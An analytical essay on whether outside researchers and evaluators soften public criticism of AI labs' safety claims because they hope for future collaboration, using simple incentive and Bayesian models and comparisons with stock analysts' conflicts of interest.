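# How expected collaboration mutes public criticism of AI safety claims

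## What it means for expected collaboration to mute criticism

AI companies publish claims about the safety of their models, and a fairly small group of outsiders checks them. Many of these outsiders hope to work with the companies, receive money from them or their staff, or be invited back. Such hopes could make public criticism rarer or milder than private opinion. This question is old in finance and science but fairly new in AI.

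Suppose a lab (a company that develops frontier AI models, the most capable of their time) rates the risk from its newest model as very low, based partly on a survey of its own staff. A university researcher reads this and thinks the sample is far too small to support the conclusion. She also has a half-written proposal for a joint project with the lab next year, and the project requires access to its unreleased models. She could publish her full objection, publish a gentler version, mention it to a friend at the lab, or say nothing and finish the proposal.

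Muting is the reduction in someone's published criticism caused by expected future dealings. It is usually only part of the gap between the criticism they would make in private and the criticism they publish. Suppose a researcher would list five faults in private. With no joint project in prospect, she would publish four, because she can't prove the fifth. With a project in prospect, she publishes three. Muting accounts for one of the two faults she leaves out. In symbols, if c is her private criticism and p(F) is what she publishes when she expects future dealings worth F, the gap is c − p(F) and the muting is p(0) − p(F). Nobody can observe p(0) and p(F) for the same person at the same moment, so studies of muting have to compare people whose prospects differ, or the same person before and after the prospects change.

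### Safety claims and who could contest them

A safety claim is a public statement by an AI lab that a model, safeguard or policy keeps some risk acceptably low. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) contains a clear example. OpenAI had concluded that its model Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It still judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. This claim rests partly on tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model. It also rests on a judgement, by the standard of OpenAI's own rulebook, about how much remaining risk is acceptable, and a critic could reject that judgement without disputing the test results.

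Labs make these claims in reports on their models and in safety frameworks, the rulebooks that set out which dangerous capabilities call for which precautions. The commonest model report is the system card, which a lab publishes with a new release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was broader, covering all the company's models, including those it runs only internally, along with the safeguards around them. Anthropic rated four catastrophic risks:

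- sabotage by AI models: "very low but not negligible"
- automated research and development: "very low"
- help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon: "very low but not negligible"
- help with novel weapons of that sort: low, "but with substantial uncertainty"

The case on misalignment (models acting on aims their makers did not intend) had become a chain of eight numbered claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026. The overall rating for that risk had also risen from very low to low, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

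Other labs work similarly. Google DeepMind (2025) described its risk assessments as including "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, gives "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development" as an example of a claim. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* now covers some of these statements by forbidding frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models.

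Academics, nonprofit researchers, rival labs and people who live on grants from funders close to the labs could all contest a safety claim. So could evaluators, outside organisations that test a lab's model or check its reasoning by agreement with the lab. A few evaluators now work inside the labs with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out to design this arrangement.

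### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting muting among these people runs as follows.

1. The critic expects valuable future dealings with the party criticised.
2. That party can see who criticised it and can vary what it gives.
3. The critic foresees this and softens or withholds public criticism.
4. Other critics do not fill the gap, and readers do not fully allow for it.

If all four hold, people publish more favourable judgements of safety claims than they hold privately, and the public ends up trusting the claims more than those people do.

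For AI, the first premise is the easiest to document. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanks the four labs for taking part and says that METR tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026. Funding and job prospects also tie some evaluators to labs. Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, drew 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, reports that one evaluator on an assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job at the time.

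Many frontier AI experts also hold equity in the labs, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), but that is a slightly different problem from expected collaboration. Shareholders lose money if a damaging review lowers the share price, so they have a reason not to publish one even anonymously.

The second premise is that a lab can see who criticised it and vary what it gives them. Seeing who criticised is usually easy, because evaluators and academics sign their work. Labs also have a lot they can vary. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier companies largely control what is assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what is published. Researchers who have no agreement with a lab are exposed too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites earlier work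 on terms of service that often prohibit safety research, so that researchers who demonstrate a flaw risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. But labs have more power over some critics than others, and a lab that could punish a critic may never do so. Transluce's donors, for example, are individuals, and a lab that disliked a Transluce report could not simply cancel its employees' gifts.

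The argument depends most on the third premise, which the documents do least to support. Bak-Coleman illustrates it with a hypothetical evaluator called Andy, who receives a lucrative job offer from the company he is assessing. Andy worries that anything short of a glowing evaluation will lose him the job and any later invitation, so he writes a favourable one. The example makes the incentive plausible but isn't evidence that anyone has acted on it.

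At least one real case also points the other way. The survey in the example at the start resembles one that Anthropic used in its February report to support the rating for automated research. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR had good reason to want more work with Anthropic, and it published the criticism anyway. This rules out the strongest version of the premise, that dependent critics never find serious fault in public. A weaker version could still be true, because criticism can be muted by degrees and outsiders can't know whether METR's private view was harsher.

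The fourth premise extends the argument from individuals to the public record. If nine researchers hold back an objection and a tenth, who wants nothing from the lab, publishes it, the record loses very little. But the tenth has to know enough to make the objection. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) concludes that, without more specific commitments or independent oversight, outsiders have a limited basis for judging whether the labs' practices are adequate. The people best placed to spot a fault may therefore be the ones with the most to lose by publishing it. Readers can discount praise from a reviewer who wants a job, but they have to guess by how much, and they may end up too trusting or dismiss honest praise.

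### Other reasons for saying little

A scarcity of attacks on safety claims does not by itself show that a field is muted. *Reading the Wind*, a study of employees and their leaders, distinguishes silence from "low voice". An employee with low voice makes few suggestions, possibly because she has none, while a silent employee has something to say and consciously withholds it. Muting is silence in this sense, motivated by expected collaboration, and at least six other things can look like it from outside.

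The simplest explanation for a mild public verdict is that the reviewer agrees with the claim. METR objected to the survey but accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, because evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests, supported it. Someone who saw only the verdict might suspect that the reviewer had been soft. Asking the reviewer again in confidence or anonymously, where criticism has no consequences for the reviewer, would test this. The private verdict will be harsher if the public one was muted and the same if the reviewer agrees.

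Ignorance is harder to separate from muting in AI than in most fields. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less certain and allowed that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. After reading the private version, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A researcher with only the public text had much less to object to, whatever she hoped to get from Anthropic. If she starts to object once she has the missing evidence, she had been quiet out of ignorance. But labs tend to share such evidence as part of a collaboration, so giving it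 to her also makes her dependent on the lab.

A critic muted by expected collaboration is legally free to speak, unlike one bound by a contract. A non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to speak ill of the company, can keep a former employee quiet even if she wants nothing more from the lab. It restricts her only on the subjects it covers, and her silence should end if the lab waives it. Legal restrictions also leave a record, whereas no one publishes a list of what a muted critic left out. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

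Politeness changes the tone of a criticism but keeps its substance. Over lunch the researcher calls the survey worthless, and in print she writes that so small a sample cannot support the lab's conclusion. If she had written only that a larger sample would be welcome in future, readers would not have learned that the conclusion was in trouble, and that would have been more than politeness. The difference can be tested by comparing a private draft with the published text, ignoring the adjectives and checking which faults survive and what the critic says follows from them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give their own account of such a comparison in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but they report that it redacted nothing and that its feedback led to minor changes and altered none of their conclusions.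 For its summary of tests on the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR signed off on the result. A reader with only the final text can't tell whether any edits changed the tone or the substance.

A critic may also hold back out of loyalty to a shared cause. She might think that this lab is more careful than its competitors, and that a public attack would mostly help the careless ones. Workplace researchers call this prosocial silence. Loyalty can be distinguished from muting when her prospects of collaboration change. A loyal critic goes on sparing the lab after she has retired or moved to another field, and she will attack a careless rival even if it might hire her. A muted critic should become less restrained once she no longer wants anything from the lab, and start holding back about wherever she next hopes to work.

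The last of the six is honest agreement among people trained alike. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes overlapping funders and careers across the evaluation organisations. Both writers treat these ties as a threat to independence, and they may well be right. But people who learned the field together could also find the same argument convincing for the same reasons, and publish exactly what they think. In that case, anonymity would change nothing. A competent reviewer from a different background would expose the problem by reading the same evidence and finding faults that the insiders don't see even in private.

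Researchers can also ask people why they kept quiet. In *Silence Among First-Line Managers in Eldercare and Their Continuous Improvement Work*, managers who had stayed silent about a problem at work rated possible reasons on a questionnaire, including fear of negative consequences, a belief that nothing would have changed, and a wish not to embarrass others. These reasons can arise together. In *Patterns and Potential Relationships of Organizational Silence Types Among Clinical Nurses*, a 2026 review, some nurses had seen concerns go nowhere while colleagues came to regard the people who raised them as troublemakers. A nurse who saw this could conclude both that speaking up is dangerous and that it is useless. Questionnaires can also ask about opinions. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* measured how far professors held back on each of a list of contested conclusions.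 Such answers are useful, but a researcher who kept quiet to protect a grant may sincerely remember it as loyalty, so evidence of what people did helps too.

Stock analysts, peer reviewers and credit rating agencies are good comparisons because they leave long records of judgements, which researchers can compare with what the judges stood to gain. Analysts show the effect of needing access to a company's managers, peer reviewers show the effect of exchanging favours with equals, and rating agency staff show the effect of a possible future job at a firm whose securities they rate.

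## When silence pays, and what readers can learn from it

A researcher who criticises a lab's safety claim may find that the lab stops dealing with her. This is direct reciprocity, in which people return a favour or a harm to whoever did it. Another lab or a funder she never criticised may also become less keen to work with her because of it. This is indirect reciprocity, in which third parties reward or punish someone for how she treated others. It depends on reputation, because the third parties rely on other people's experience of her as well as their own, as Nowak and Sigmund (2005) explain in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*.

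The sociologist Alvin Gouldner thought that every society has a moral rule about returning favours. In *La norma de reciprocidad*, the Spanish translation of his essay, Gouldner (1960) says the rule requires, at a minimum, that people help those who have helped them and do not injure them. The obligation is greater if the recipient badly needed the help or the giver had little to spare. Until the recipient returns the favour, she should at least keep the peace with the giver. So a researcher who spent the spring using a lab's unreleased models for free might be reluctant to attack its safety claims in the summer, even if she had no plans to work with the lab again. That reluctance would be gratitude for past favours, whereas muting comes from expected ones. In practice the two are hard to separate, and Gouldner pointed out that the norm also appeals to selfish people, since anyone who wants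 help later has a reason to give it now.

Under indirect reciprocity, a critic's reputation depends a lot on whether onlookers can tell that the criticism was deserved. Nowak and Sigmund review models in which players gain good or bad names by helping or refusing to help each other. If onlookers record only whether a player helped, someone who refuses to help a cheat gets a bad name. Among the more refined ways of judging players, only eight both sustain cooperation and resist takeover by other strategies, and all eight excuse a justified refusal. These methods also require much more information, because an onlooker has to know how the other player had behaved, and towards whom. A critic's good name is similarly safest among people who know enough to judge the lab's claim for themselves, and there may not be many of them.

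### The critic's rule

The simplest threat in a repeated game is to cooperate until the other player lets you down once, and then never cooperate again. Such threats can sustain cooperation if further rounds are likely enough, because each player has to weigh one round's gain against the loss of cooperation in every later round. A lab's critic has to make a similar calculation, but the lab might not notice the criticism or might not mind it.

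Let b be her private benefit from speaking, which could include professional credit and a clear conscience. Let v be the value of the relationship to her in each later period, say each year, and q the chance that speaking ends it. Finally, let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight she gives to next year compared with this one. The future relationship is then worth δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, which adds up to vδ/(1 − δ). She should speak if

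b ≥ q·v·δ/(1 − δ)

Suppose that b = 5, v = 10, δ = 0.9 and q = 0.2. The relationship is worth 90 to her, so a one-in-five chance of losing it means an expected loss of 18. That is far more than b, so she says nothing. The lab doesn't have to be especially vindictive, because she would stay quiet at any q above about 5.6%.

If publishing anonymously cut q to 0.02, the expected loss would fall to 1.8. She would also lose the credit, so she would speak only if the rest of b were worth at least 1.8. A critic who is about to leave the field has a lower δ, which covers both her patience and the chance that she will still be around to enjoy the relationship. If her δ is 0.5, the relationship is worth only 10, the expected loss is 2, and she speaks under her own name.

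The rule predicts that people who are leaving, outsiders and anonymous critics will speak first. Outsiders speak early because v, the value of the relationship over the next best alternative, is close to zero for them. A researcher who could easily run the same project with a different lab also loses little by criticizing the first, unless the second lab holds the criticism against her too. Rival labs seem like outsiders, but they can criticize each other in return, so they won't necessarily speak early.

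These predictions are useful but not conclusive. Someone who left a lab's circle after a quarrel would probably be harsher than her former colleagues, whatever happened to her δ. The evidence would be stronger if people who left for unrelated reasons, such as retirement, also became more critical.

A muted critic often publishes something milder instead of staying silent, an option not considered so far. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, let people choose how much to say. In their model, each person has a level of dissent she would like to express, from 0 to 1, and a level of boldness, which is how much she cares about expressing it compared with avoiding punishment. An authority, such as a government or a company, tolerates dissent up to some level and punishes whatever it notices above that. It is more likely to notice strong dissent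 than weak.

The form of the punishment affects which criticisms people hold back. If every offence brings the same punishment, a bold person with severe objections publishes them in full, while an equally bold person with moderate ones publishes only what the authority tolerates. If punishment grows with the offence, critics can publish moderate objections in full but tone down severe ones. Suppose a lab tolerates criticism up to 0.1, notices even the mildest remark half the time, and punishes in proportion with a severity of 1. By the model's formula, a critic with a boldness of 0.75 will never publish more than 0.3. If her private criticism is 0.2, she publishes all of it. If it is 0.4 or 0.9, she publishes 0.3. Either form of punishment seems possible in AI. Losing all access to a lab would be a fixed punishment, and a cooler welcome next time would be closer to a proportional one.

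Daymude and colleagues also show that an authority never has to punish anyone if it tolerates no dissent, sees all of it, and credibly threatens a severe enough punishment, because everyone has already given in. So if no lab had ever dropped a critic, that wouldn't prove whether critics have anything to fear.

### Criticism as a public good

Suppose that a thousand people would each gain 1 from learning about the flaw. The critic's objection is then worth 1,000 to them, while she loses 18 by making it and gets back 5. Together they could easily make up her net loss of 13, but each of them can read the criticism without contributing once it exists, so none has much reason to contribute. This makes criticism a public good, which people can use without contributing to it and without leaving less for others. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods.

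More critics don't necessarily solve the problem. Part of b may be the satisfaction of getting the flaw fixed, and a critic gets that without speaking up if somebody else reports it. So if five people notice the flaw, each can wait for one of the others to report it.

Early critics may also make it safer for others to speak later, though they take the punishment themselves. When Daymude and colleagues simulated an authority that starts out moderate and adjusts its policy step by step, how well it suppressed dissent depended heavily on how much punishment people would withstand at the start. Punishing people is a burden on the authority too, so early defiance can deter it from adopting harsher policies.

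Some people are willing to speak up even when silence would serve them better. *Social Reciprocity* (Carpenter and Matthews, 2004) describes an experiment that found people who show disapproval when someone violates a widely held norm, at some loss to themselves and without regard to future payoffs. The paper calls this behaviour social reciprocity. Such a person has a large b, and may speak even when she expects to lose the relationship. METR's published objection to Anthropic's staff survey could be an example, although an evaluator can also benefit from a reputation for candour.

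### What silence is worth as evidence

A reader who sees no criticism of a safety claim has to decide how much this should reassure her. Suppose that 30% of safety claims have a serious flaw, that a critic who examines a flawed claim notices the flaw 80% of the time, and that critics never raise false alarms. Any criticism then proves that there is a flaw. If s is the chance that a critic says nothing about a flawed claim, Bayes' rule gives the chance of a flaw after silence:

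P(flaw | silence) = 0.3s / (0.3s + 0.7)

A candid critic is silent about a flaw only if she misses it, so s is 0.2 and her silence lowers the chance of a flaw from 30% to 7.9%, which is quite reassuring. If three quarters of the critics who notice a flaw keep quiet, s rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8. Silence then lowers the chance only to 25.5%, so the reader learns little from it.

Silence from more critics is better evidence that a claim is sound, but much less so if the critics share a reason for keeping quiet. If five critics examine the claim and each has separate reasons for keeping quiet, the chance that none of them mentions a real flaw is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Their silence then lowers the chance of a flaw to 12.3%. But the five may share one reason, such as hoping to join the same lab's next testing programme. Suppose this reason keeps all five quiet three quarters of the time and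 leaves them free to speak the rest of the time. The chance that nobody mentions a real flaw is then just over 0.75, and their silence lowers the chance of a flaw only to 24.3%.

| Number of silent critics | All candid | Muted independently | Muted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 12.3% | 24.3% |
| 20 | practically 0% | 0.5% | 24.3% |

When critics share a reason to stay silent, going from five critics to twenty makes no visible difference to the chance of a flaw. Adding one outsider who doesn't share that reason would tell readers more than adding those fifteen critics, because her silence alone would lower the chance from 24.3% to about 6%. The table also overstates a bit how much readers can learn from a large group's silence, since it assumes that critics notice flaws independently, and people with the same training may well overlook the same things.

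### Whether readers can correct for the bias

Economists have studied distorted public speech mostly in politics. Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification, "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference" (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). The private preference is what the person would express without social pressure. Kuran's idea is broader than muting because the pressure can come from something other than future dealings, and the person may profess something she doesn't believe instead of just saying less.

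Whether a critic speaks also depends on what other critics say publicly. A lab can drop one critic more easily than a dozen, so q probably falls as more people speak. If it fell from 0.2 to 0.05, the researcher's expected loss would fall from 18 to 4.5 and she would join in. A group of critics who privately agree could therefore stay silent for a long time, each assuming the others have no objections, and then all speak within a week of the first objection.

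People can distort what they say even if nobody threatens them. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an honest adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants, and who cares about her reputation only because she wants him to believe her next time. One of Morris's examples is a Cold War analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but didn't want to seem soft on communism.

In an AI version, a regulator might think that his adviser is equally likely to be honest or to be biased towards restricting AI whatever the facts. The adviser has private evidence about whether a model is dangerous, and this evidence is correct three times in four. Suppose for now that an honest adviser reports her evidence truthfully and a biased one always reports danger. If she reports that the model is safe, the regulator concludes that she is honest. If she reports danger and turns out to be right,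 his confidence in her honesty falls from 50% to 43%, because a biased adviser was more likely than an honest one to report danger. If she turns out to be wrong, it falls to 20%.

A correct warning therefore reduces the regulator's trust in an honest adviser, which gives her a reason to call a dangerous model safe. Morris proves that if she cares enough about later decisions, her advice conveys no useful information. This would happen even if the labs forgave every critic, because she is afraid of losing the regulator's future attention.

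The adviser's information is certain to be lost entirely only when the current decision matters little compared with later ones, so the gravest warnings have the best chance of getting through. Evidence she can prove is also safer for her to report than a judgement others must take on trust. A repeatable method of defeating a safeguard should therefore reach the public more easily than an expert's feeling that the safeguard is weak. The problem may also disappear if the regulator suspects some advisers of bias against the labs and others of bias in their favour, since neither a critical nor a favourable report then marks the adviser as biased. This is arguably closer to the situation in AI. In the model, reputation can also restrain biased advisers and help the regulator recognise them.

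One objection is that readers who know critics hold back can allow for it, much as employers learn to read faint praise in a reference letter. A reader who knows that three quarters of critics keep quiet will use the figure of 25.5% instead of 7.9%, and won't be misled. Morris partly agrees. In his model, the decision maker understands the adviser's incentives, so reputational concerns can leave him with less information but can't bias his decision on average.

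The lost information still matters. Out of 100 safety claims, 30 have a flaw. A candid critic exposes 24 of these and leaves 6 hidden among the 76 claims she doesn't criticise. A critic muted three quarters of the time exposes 6 and leaves 24 hidden among 94. The well-informed reader knows that about a quarter of those 94 claims are flawed, but not which ones. If she is a regulator, she can distrust them all a little or inspect them all at great expense.

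Readers can sometimes fully correct for what critics leave out. Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, studied the question with a model and experiments on students. In the model, if everyone cares equally about how others see them, public statements can exaggerate private views in a way that a sophisticated audience can correct for. If every critic published one fault fewer than she would have without the prospect of a project, readers could add one. This correction fails when critics leave out different amounts, since a review listing three faults might come from a critic who left out none or from one who left out two. It can also fail among otherwise identical critics if there is a limit to how much criticism they dare to publish. The critics above who would privately put their objections at 0.4 and 0.9 both published 0.3, so readers could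 not tell them apart.

The experiment suggests that people do differ in how much social pressure changes the views they express. Students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, rated their agreement with statements on contested subjects such as reparations for slavery. Some were promised complete anonymity, while others got hints that fellow participants might see their answers and names. In his 2021 draft, Braghieri reported that the second group's answers were on average 0.24 standard deviations closer to the view students considered more acceptable on campus. Moderates and conservatives shifted much more than liberals. He also checked how well the answers predicted the students' backgrounds and their behaviour in tasks with something at stake. By the published estimate, which Orlando reports in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, public answers were 30 to 50 percent less informative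 than private ones. These students risked only some embarrassment, so the figures can't be applied to researchers with a career to protect. But the experiment does show that public answers can lose information that even the best possible correction can't recover.

Real readers do worse than that. Braghieri paid other students to predict the results. They guessed the average gap between public and private answers fairly well, but most failed to see that political ideology mainly determined who shifted. As a result, they thought public agreement with certain statements was a much better guide to a speaker's politics than it was.

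Readers of safety claims could make a similar mistake about groups. Suppose a reader correctly believes that three quarters of critics who notice a flaw keep quiet, but assumes that each has her own reasons. If twenty critics say nothing, the reader will put the chance of a flaw at 0.5%. If the critics all had the same reason for keeping quiet, the chance is 24.3%.

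## Dependence on access: stock analysts and the companies they rate

Stock analysts publish judgements of companies whose managers they also need to talk to. A sell-side analyst works for a bank or brokerage firm and writes reports for investors on a set of companies, usually in one industry. A report normally includes an earnings forecast, which predicts the company's profit per share, and a recommendation on a scale from "strong buy" to "strong sell". The analyst's most important readers are institutional investors, such as large funds.

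Few of these readers pay for the reports directly. The analyst's employer pays her mainly from commissions on clients' share trades and fees from investment banking, which includes selling new shares and bonds for companies. According to *Broker Trading Volume*, a study of 18 large US brokerage houses, institutional investors periodically vote on which brokers gave them the best service, including research, and then send more trades to the winners. An analyst therefore serves both investors who want early warning of a company's problems and a bank that may want that company's business.

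A stock analyst also needs access to the managers of the companies she rates. Brown, Call, Clement and Sharp (2015) surveyed 365 analysts and interviewed 18 in follow-ups. The analysts found private communication with managers more useful for their forecasts and recommendations than their own primary research. Much of this contact goes through investor relations officers, who control access to senior managers. Brown, Call and colleagues (2018) surveyed 610 of these officers for *Managing the Narrative*, and the value of private communication was again a main theme. This is a case of access dependence, in which someone needs information, systems or meetings that the party they judge can grant or withhold.

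Stock analysts' published opinions tend to be favorable. From 1995 to 2001, only 4% of recommendations on established stocks were "underperform" or "sell", even though the internet bubble burst during those years, according to *Affiliated Mutual Funds and Analyst Optimism* (Mola and Guidolin, 2007). But the 4% figure can't show how much criticism analysts withheld to keep their access, because they had several other reasons to be positive. Comparing analysts who had more to gain from a company with analysts who had less provides better evidence.

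### Favours and retaliation

For *Sociopolitical Dynamics in Relations Between Top Managers and Security Analysts* (2008), Westphal and Clement surveyed some 1,800 analysts and hundreds of executives in the early 2000s, and also held interviews. They wanted to know which favours executives did for analysts and whether the analysts later gave more positive ratings as a result.

In the version of the study presented in 2007, 63% of analysts had received a favour from an executive, International Business Times reported. The most common was an introduction to an executive at another company, mentioned by nearly a third of respondents. Executives also gave career advice, met analysts' clients, recommended analysts for jobs and helped them get into private clubs.

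Executives did more favours for analysts when earnings had fallen further short of the market's expectations. Star analysts and those at large brokerage firms got the most, according to Brauer and Wiersema's (2023) review of the field, *Analyzing Analyst Research*. Investors react more strongly when a star changes a recommendation, so executives probably most wanted to avoid downgrades from these analysts.

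The favours seem to have worked. Analysts who had received two were half as likely as their colleagues to downgrade the company after poor results, according to a Financial Times article that Emmanuel (2007) quotes in *Stupid Executive Tricks*.

Executives may simply be nicer to analysts who already like the company, in which case the favours would accompany mild ratings without causing them. But this doesn't explain very well why executives did more favours after bad results. An executive trying to prevent a downgrade has little reason to do favours for an analyst who was never going to issue one. If executives mostly courted the analysts they were worried about, the comparison would understate the effect of the favours.

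Executives also punished analysts who downgraded, by doing fewer favours for them and cutting off their personal access. Other analysts who knew about this became less likely to downgrade the company. This is the study's best evidence of muting. An analyst who spares a company after receiving a favour may be repaying a debt, as Gouldner's norm of reciprocity requires, but one who does so after watching a colleague lose favours is more likely to be protecting her own future ones. A company can therefore quiet several analysts by punishing one. Their agreement is then weaker evidence, since they all have the same reason to keep quiet.

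The punishments were often small. In a 2005 survey of 732 analysts, nearly 40% said they felt cut off from a company after a downgrade, according to IR Impact's *Companies deter sell-side objectivity* (2005). For example, companies took longer to answer their queries or did not let them ask questions on the quarterly conference call. The survey recorded analysts' impressions, and a slow reply may just mean that someone was busy.

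Chen and Matsumoto looked for retaliation in analysts' forecasts instead of surveying them. If managers tell an analyst less after she downgrades their company, her forecasts should improve less than those of analysts who stayed favourable. They found this pattern in the years before October 2000 (University of Washington, *stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations*, 2006). A federal rule then barred companies from giving important information only to selected analysts, and the difference was no longer statistically detectable. Yet many analysts still felt cut off in 2005. Managers could still snub an analyst, wasting her time and embarrassing her in front of clients, without making her forecasts measurably worse.

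Brauer and Wiersema describe a 2012 study by Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, which found that companies tended to give board seats to analysts who had recommended their shares highly, even though these analysts' forecasts may have been less accurate. An ambitious analyst who praised a company could therefore benefit long after she had stopped needing its managers for her reports.

Salmon (2007), in *To Get Good Research, Phone the Analyst, Don't Read his Reports*, suspected that analysts were more candid on the phone with clients because executives could read their reports but couldn't hear their calls. A New York Times article that Mola and Guidolin quote similarly reports that official ratings "almost never come up" in candid conversations between analysts and institutional investors. Neither source is systematic evidence, but if they are right, large clients hear the analyst's private view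 while everyone else reads a milder one.

An analyst may also keep quiet because she misjudges what her colleagues think. Brauer and Wiersema describe research by Zhu and Westphal (2011) on companies' plans to buy back their own shares. Analysts responded to these plans with positive recommendations and forecasts despite private doubts, because they underestimated how many other analysts shared those doubts. Analysts who communicated often with each other were less prone to this mistake. Keeping quiet for this reason is not muting, since it comes from a wrong belief about colleagues and not from expected dealings with the company.

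Criticism can also benefit the critic. In the 2015 survey by Brown and his co-authors, analysts said that forecasts and recommendations well below the consensus often made them more credible with their clients. Sheryl Skolnick, a health-care analyst, told International Business Times that there was "certainly no love lost" between her and several of the management teams she covered. In the critic's rule, b, the private benefit of speaking, can be large when the people who reward the critic lose money if nobody warns them. Few customers pay AI evaluators for early warnings on anything like this scale.

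### Rating a business partner

AI researchers and evaluators often judge people they might work with, and analysts who rate other banks are in a similar position. A company selling new shares or bonds usually hires a lead bank, which invites other banks into a syndicate that helps with the sale. Membership brings fees and can lead to a bigger role in later deals. Many investment banks are also listed companies, so an analyst may have to publish a recommendation on the shares of a bank that decides whether to invite her employer to its next deal.

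*Are Analysts' Recommendations for Other Investment Banks Biased?* (Devos, 2014) found that analysts were significantly more optimistic about investment banks that had shared a syndicate with their own bank in the previous year. Analysts also tended to upgrade another bank just before their own bank began working with it. Banks whose analysts were relatively optimistic received more syndicate appointments the following year.

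The timing matters because an upgrade before the first joint deal can't result from the good opinion that colleagues may honestly form of each other by working together. Devos concludes that banks use optimism to court the lead bank. But a bank with improving prospects might also attract honest upgrades and lead more deals, for which it needs more partners. Devos found no convincing evidence that the banks' credit ratings or standing as underwriters mattered much to his results, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

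The pressure extends to companies that the analyst's employer has no business with. In *Does Reciprocity Affect Analysts’ Incentives to Release Timely Information?*, Connie Mao and a co-author found that analysts at banks that depended on larger banks for invitations to underwriting syndicates were slow to release bad news about the larger banks' clients, even though their own employers earned no fees from those clients. Banks that refused to delay downgrades temporarily received fewer invitations in retaliation, according to the Fox School of Business' *How reciprocity lead to conflicts of interest in underwriter syndications*.

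These analysts did eventually publish their criticism, so comparing only their final opinions would miss the effect. But investors who bought the shares in the meantime did so without seeing that criticism. A reviewer of an AI model could similarly publish a serious objection a month after the model's release, too late to affect the decision to release it.

Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm (2006) found that analysts gave positive recommendations in the hope of winning underwriting work, the job of selling a company's securities, but that the recommendations didn't win it. Devos looked at invitations from other banks instead, so both results could be right. Expecting a reward may be enough to make people mute their criticism, even if the reward never comes.

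### Optimism where it is hard to check

If analysts flatter companies for gain, they should do so mostly where they are unlikely to get caught. Ergungor, Madureira and colleagues tested this in *Banking Relationships and Sell-Side Research* (2011) by studying analysts at banks that had lent money to the companies the analysts covered. A lending bank sees private information about the borrower and stands to lose money if the borrower fails, so its analysts ought to be unusually well informed.

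Their earnings forecasts were more accurate than those of other analysts covering the same companies, but only after the loan began. The improvement was about as large as the advantage other studies had found for star analysts. The same analysts were too optimistic in their recommendations and long-term growth forecasts, both before and after the loan. Ergungor and colleagues also checked how profitable the recommendations were and concluded that the extra optimism was unwarranted.

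These judgements differ in how easily readers can check them. A company soon announces its earnings, and anybody can compare them with the forecast. A long-term growth forecast has no precise end date, and by the time it looks wrong the analyst can blame a recession or a new competitor. Recommendations are hard to check for the same reasons.

Suppose that an analyst gains g by pleasing the borrower, that readers have a chance d of finding out that she was wrong, and that being found out would cost her R in reputation. Flattery is worthwhile for her if

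g > d·R

Suppose an analyst gains g = 2 by flattering a company and loses R = 20 if she is caught. If the chance of being caught, d, is 0.9 for an earnings forecast, her expected loss from flattery is 18, which is more than she gains, so she stays accurate. If d is only 0.05 for a growth forecast, her expected loss is 1, so she flatters. She can therefore give an accurate earnings forecast and a flattering growth forecast in the same report on the company.

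The extra accuracy appears only after the loan is made, so it probably comes from what the bank learns as a lender or from following the borrower more closely. The optimism is already there before the loan, when the bank may still be hoping to win the borrower's business. It could also be sincere, since banks prefer to lend to companies they think highly of, even if that opinion is mistaken.

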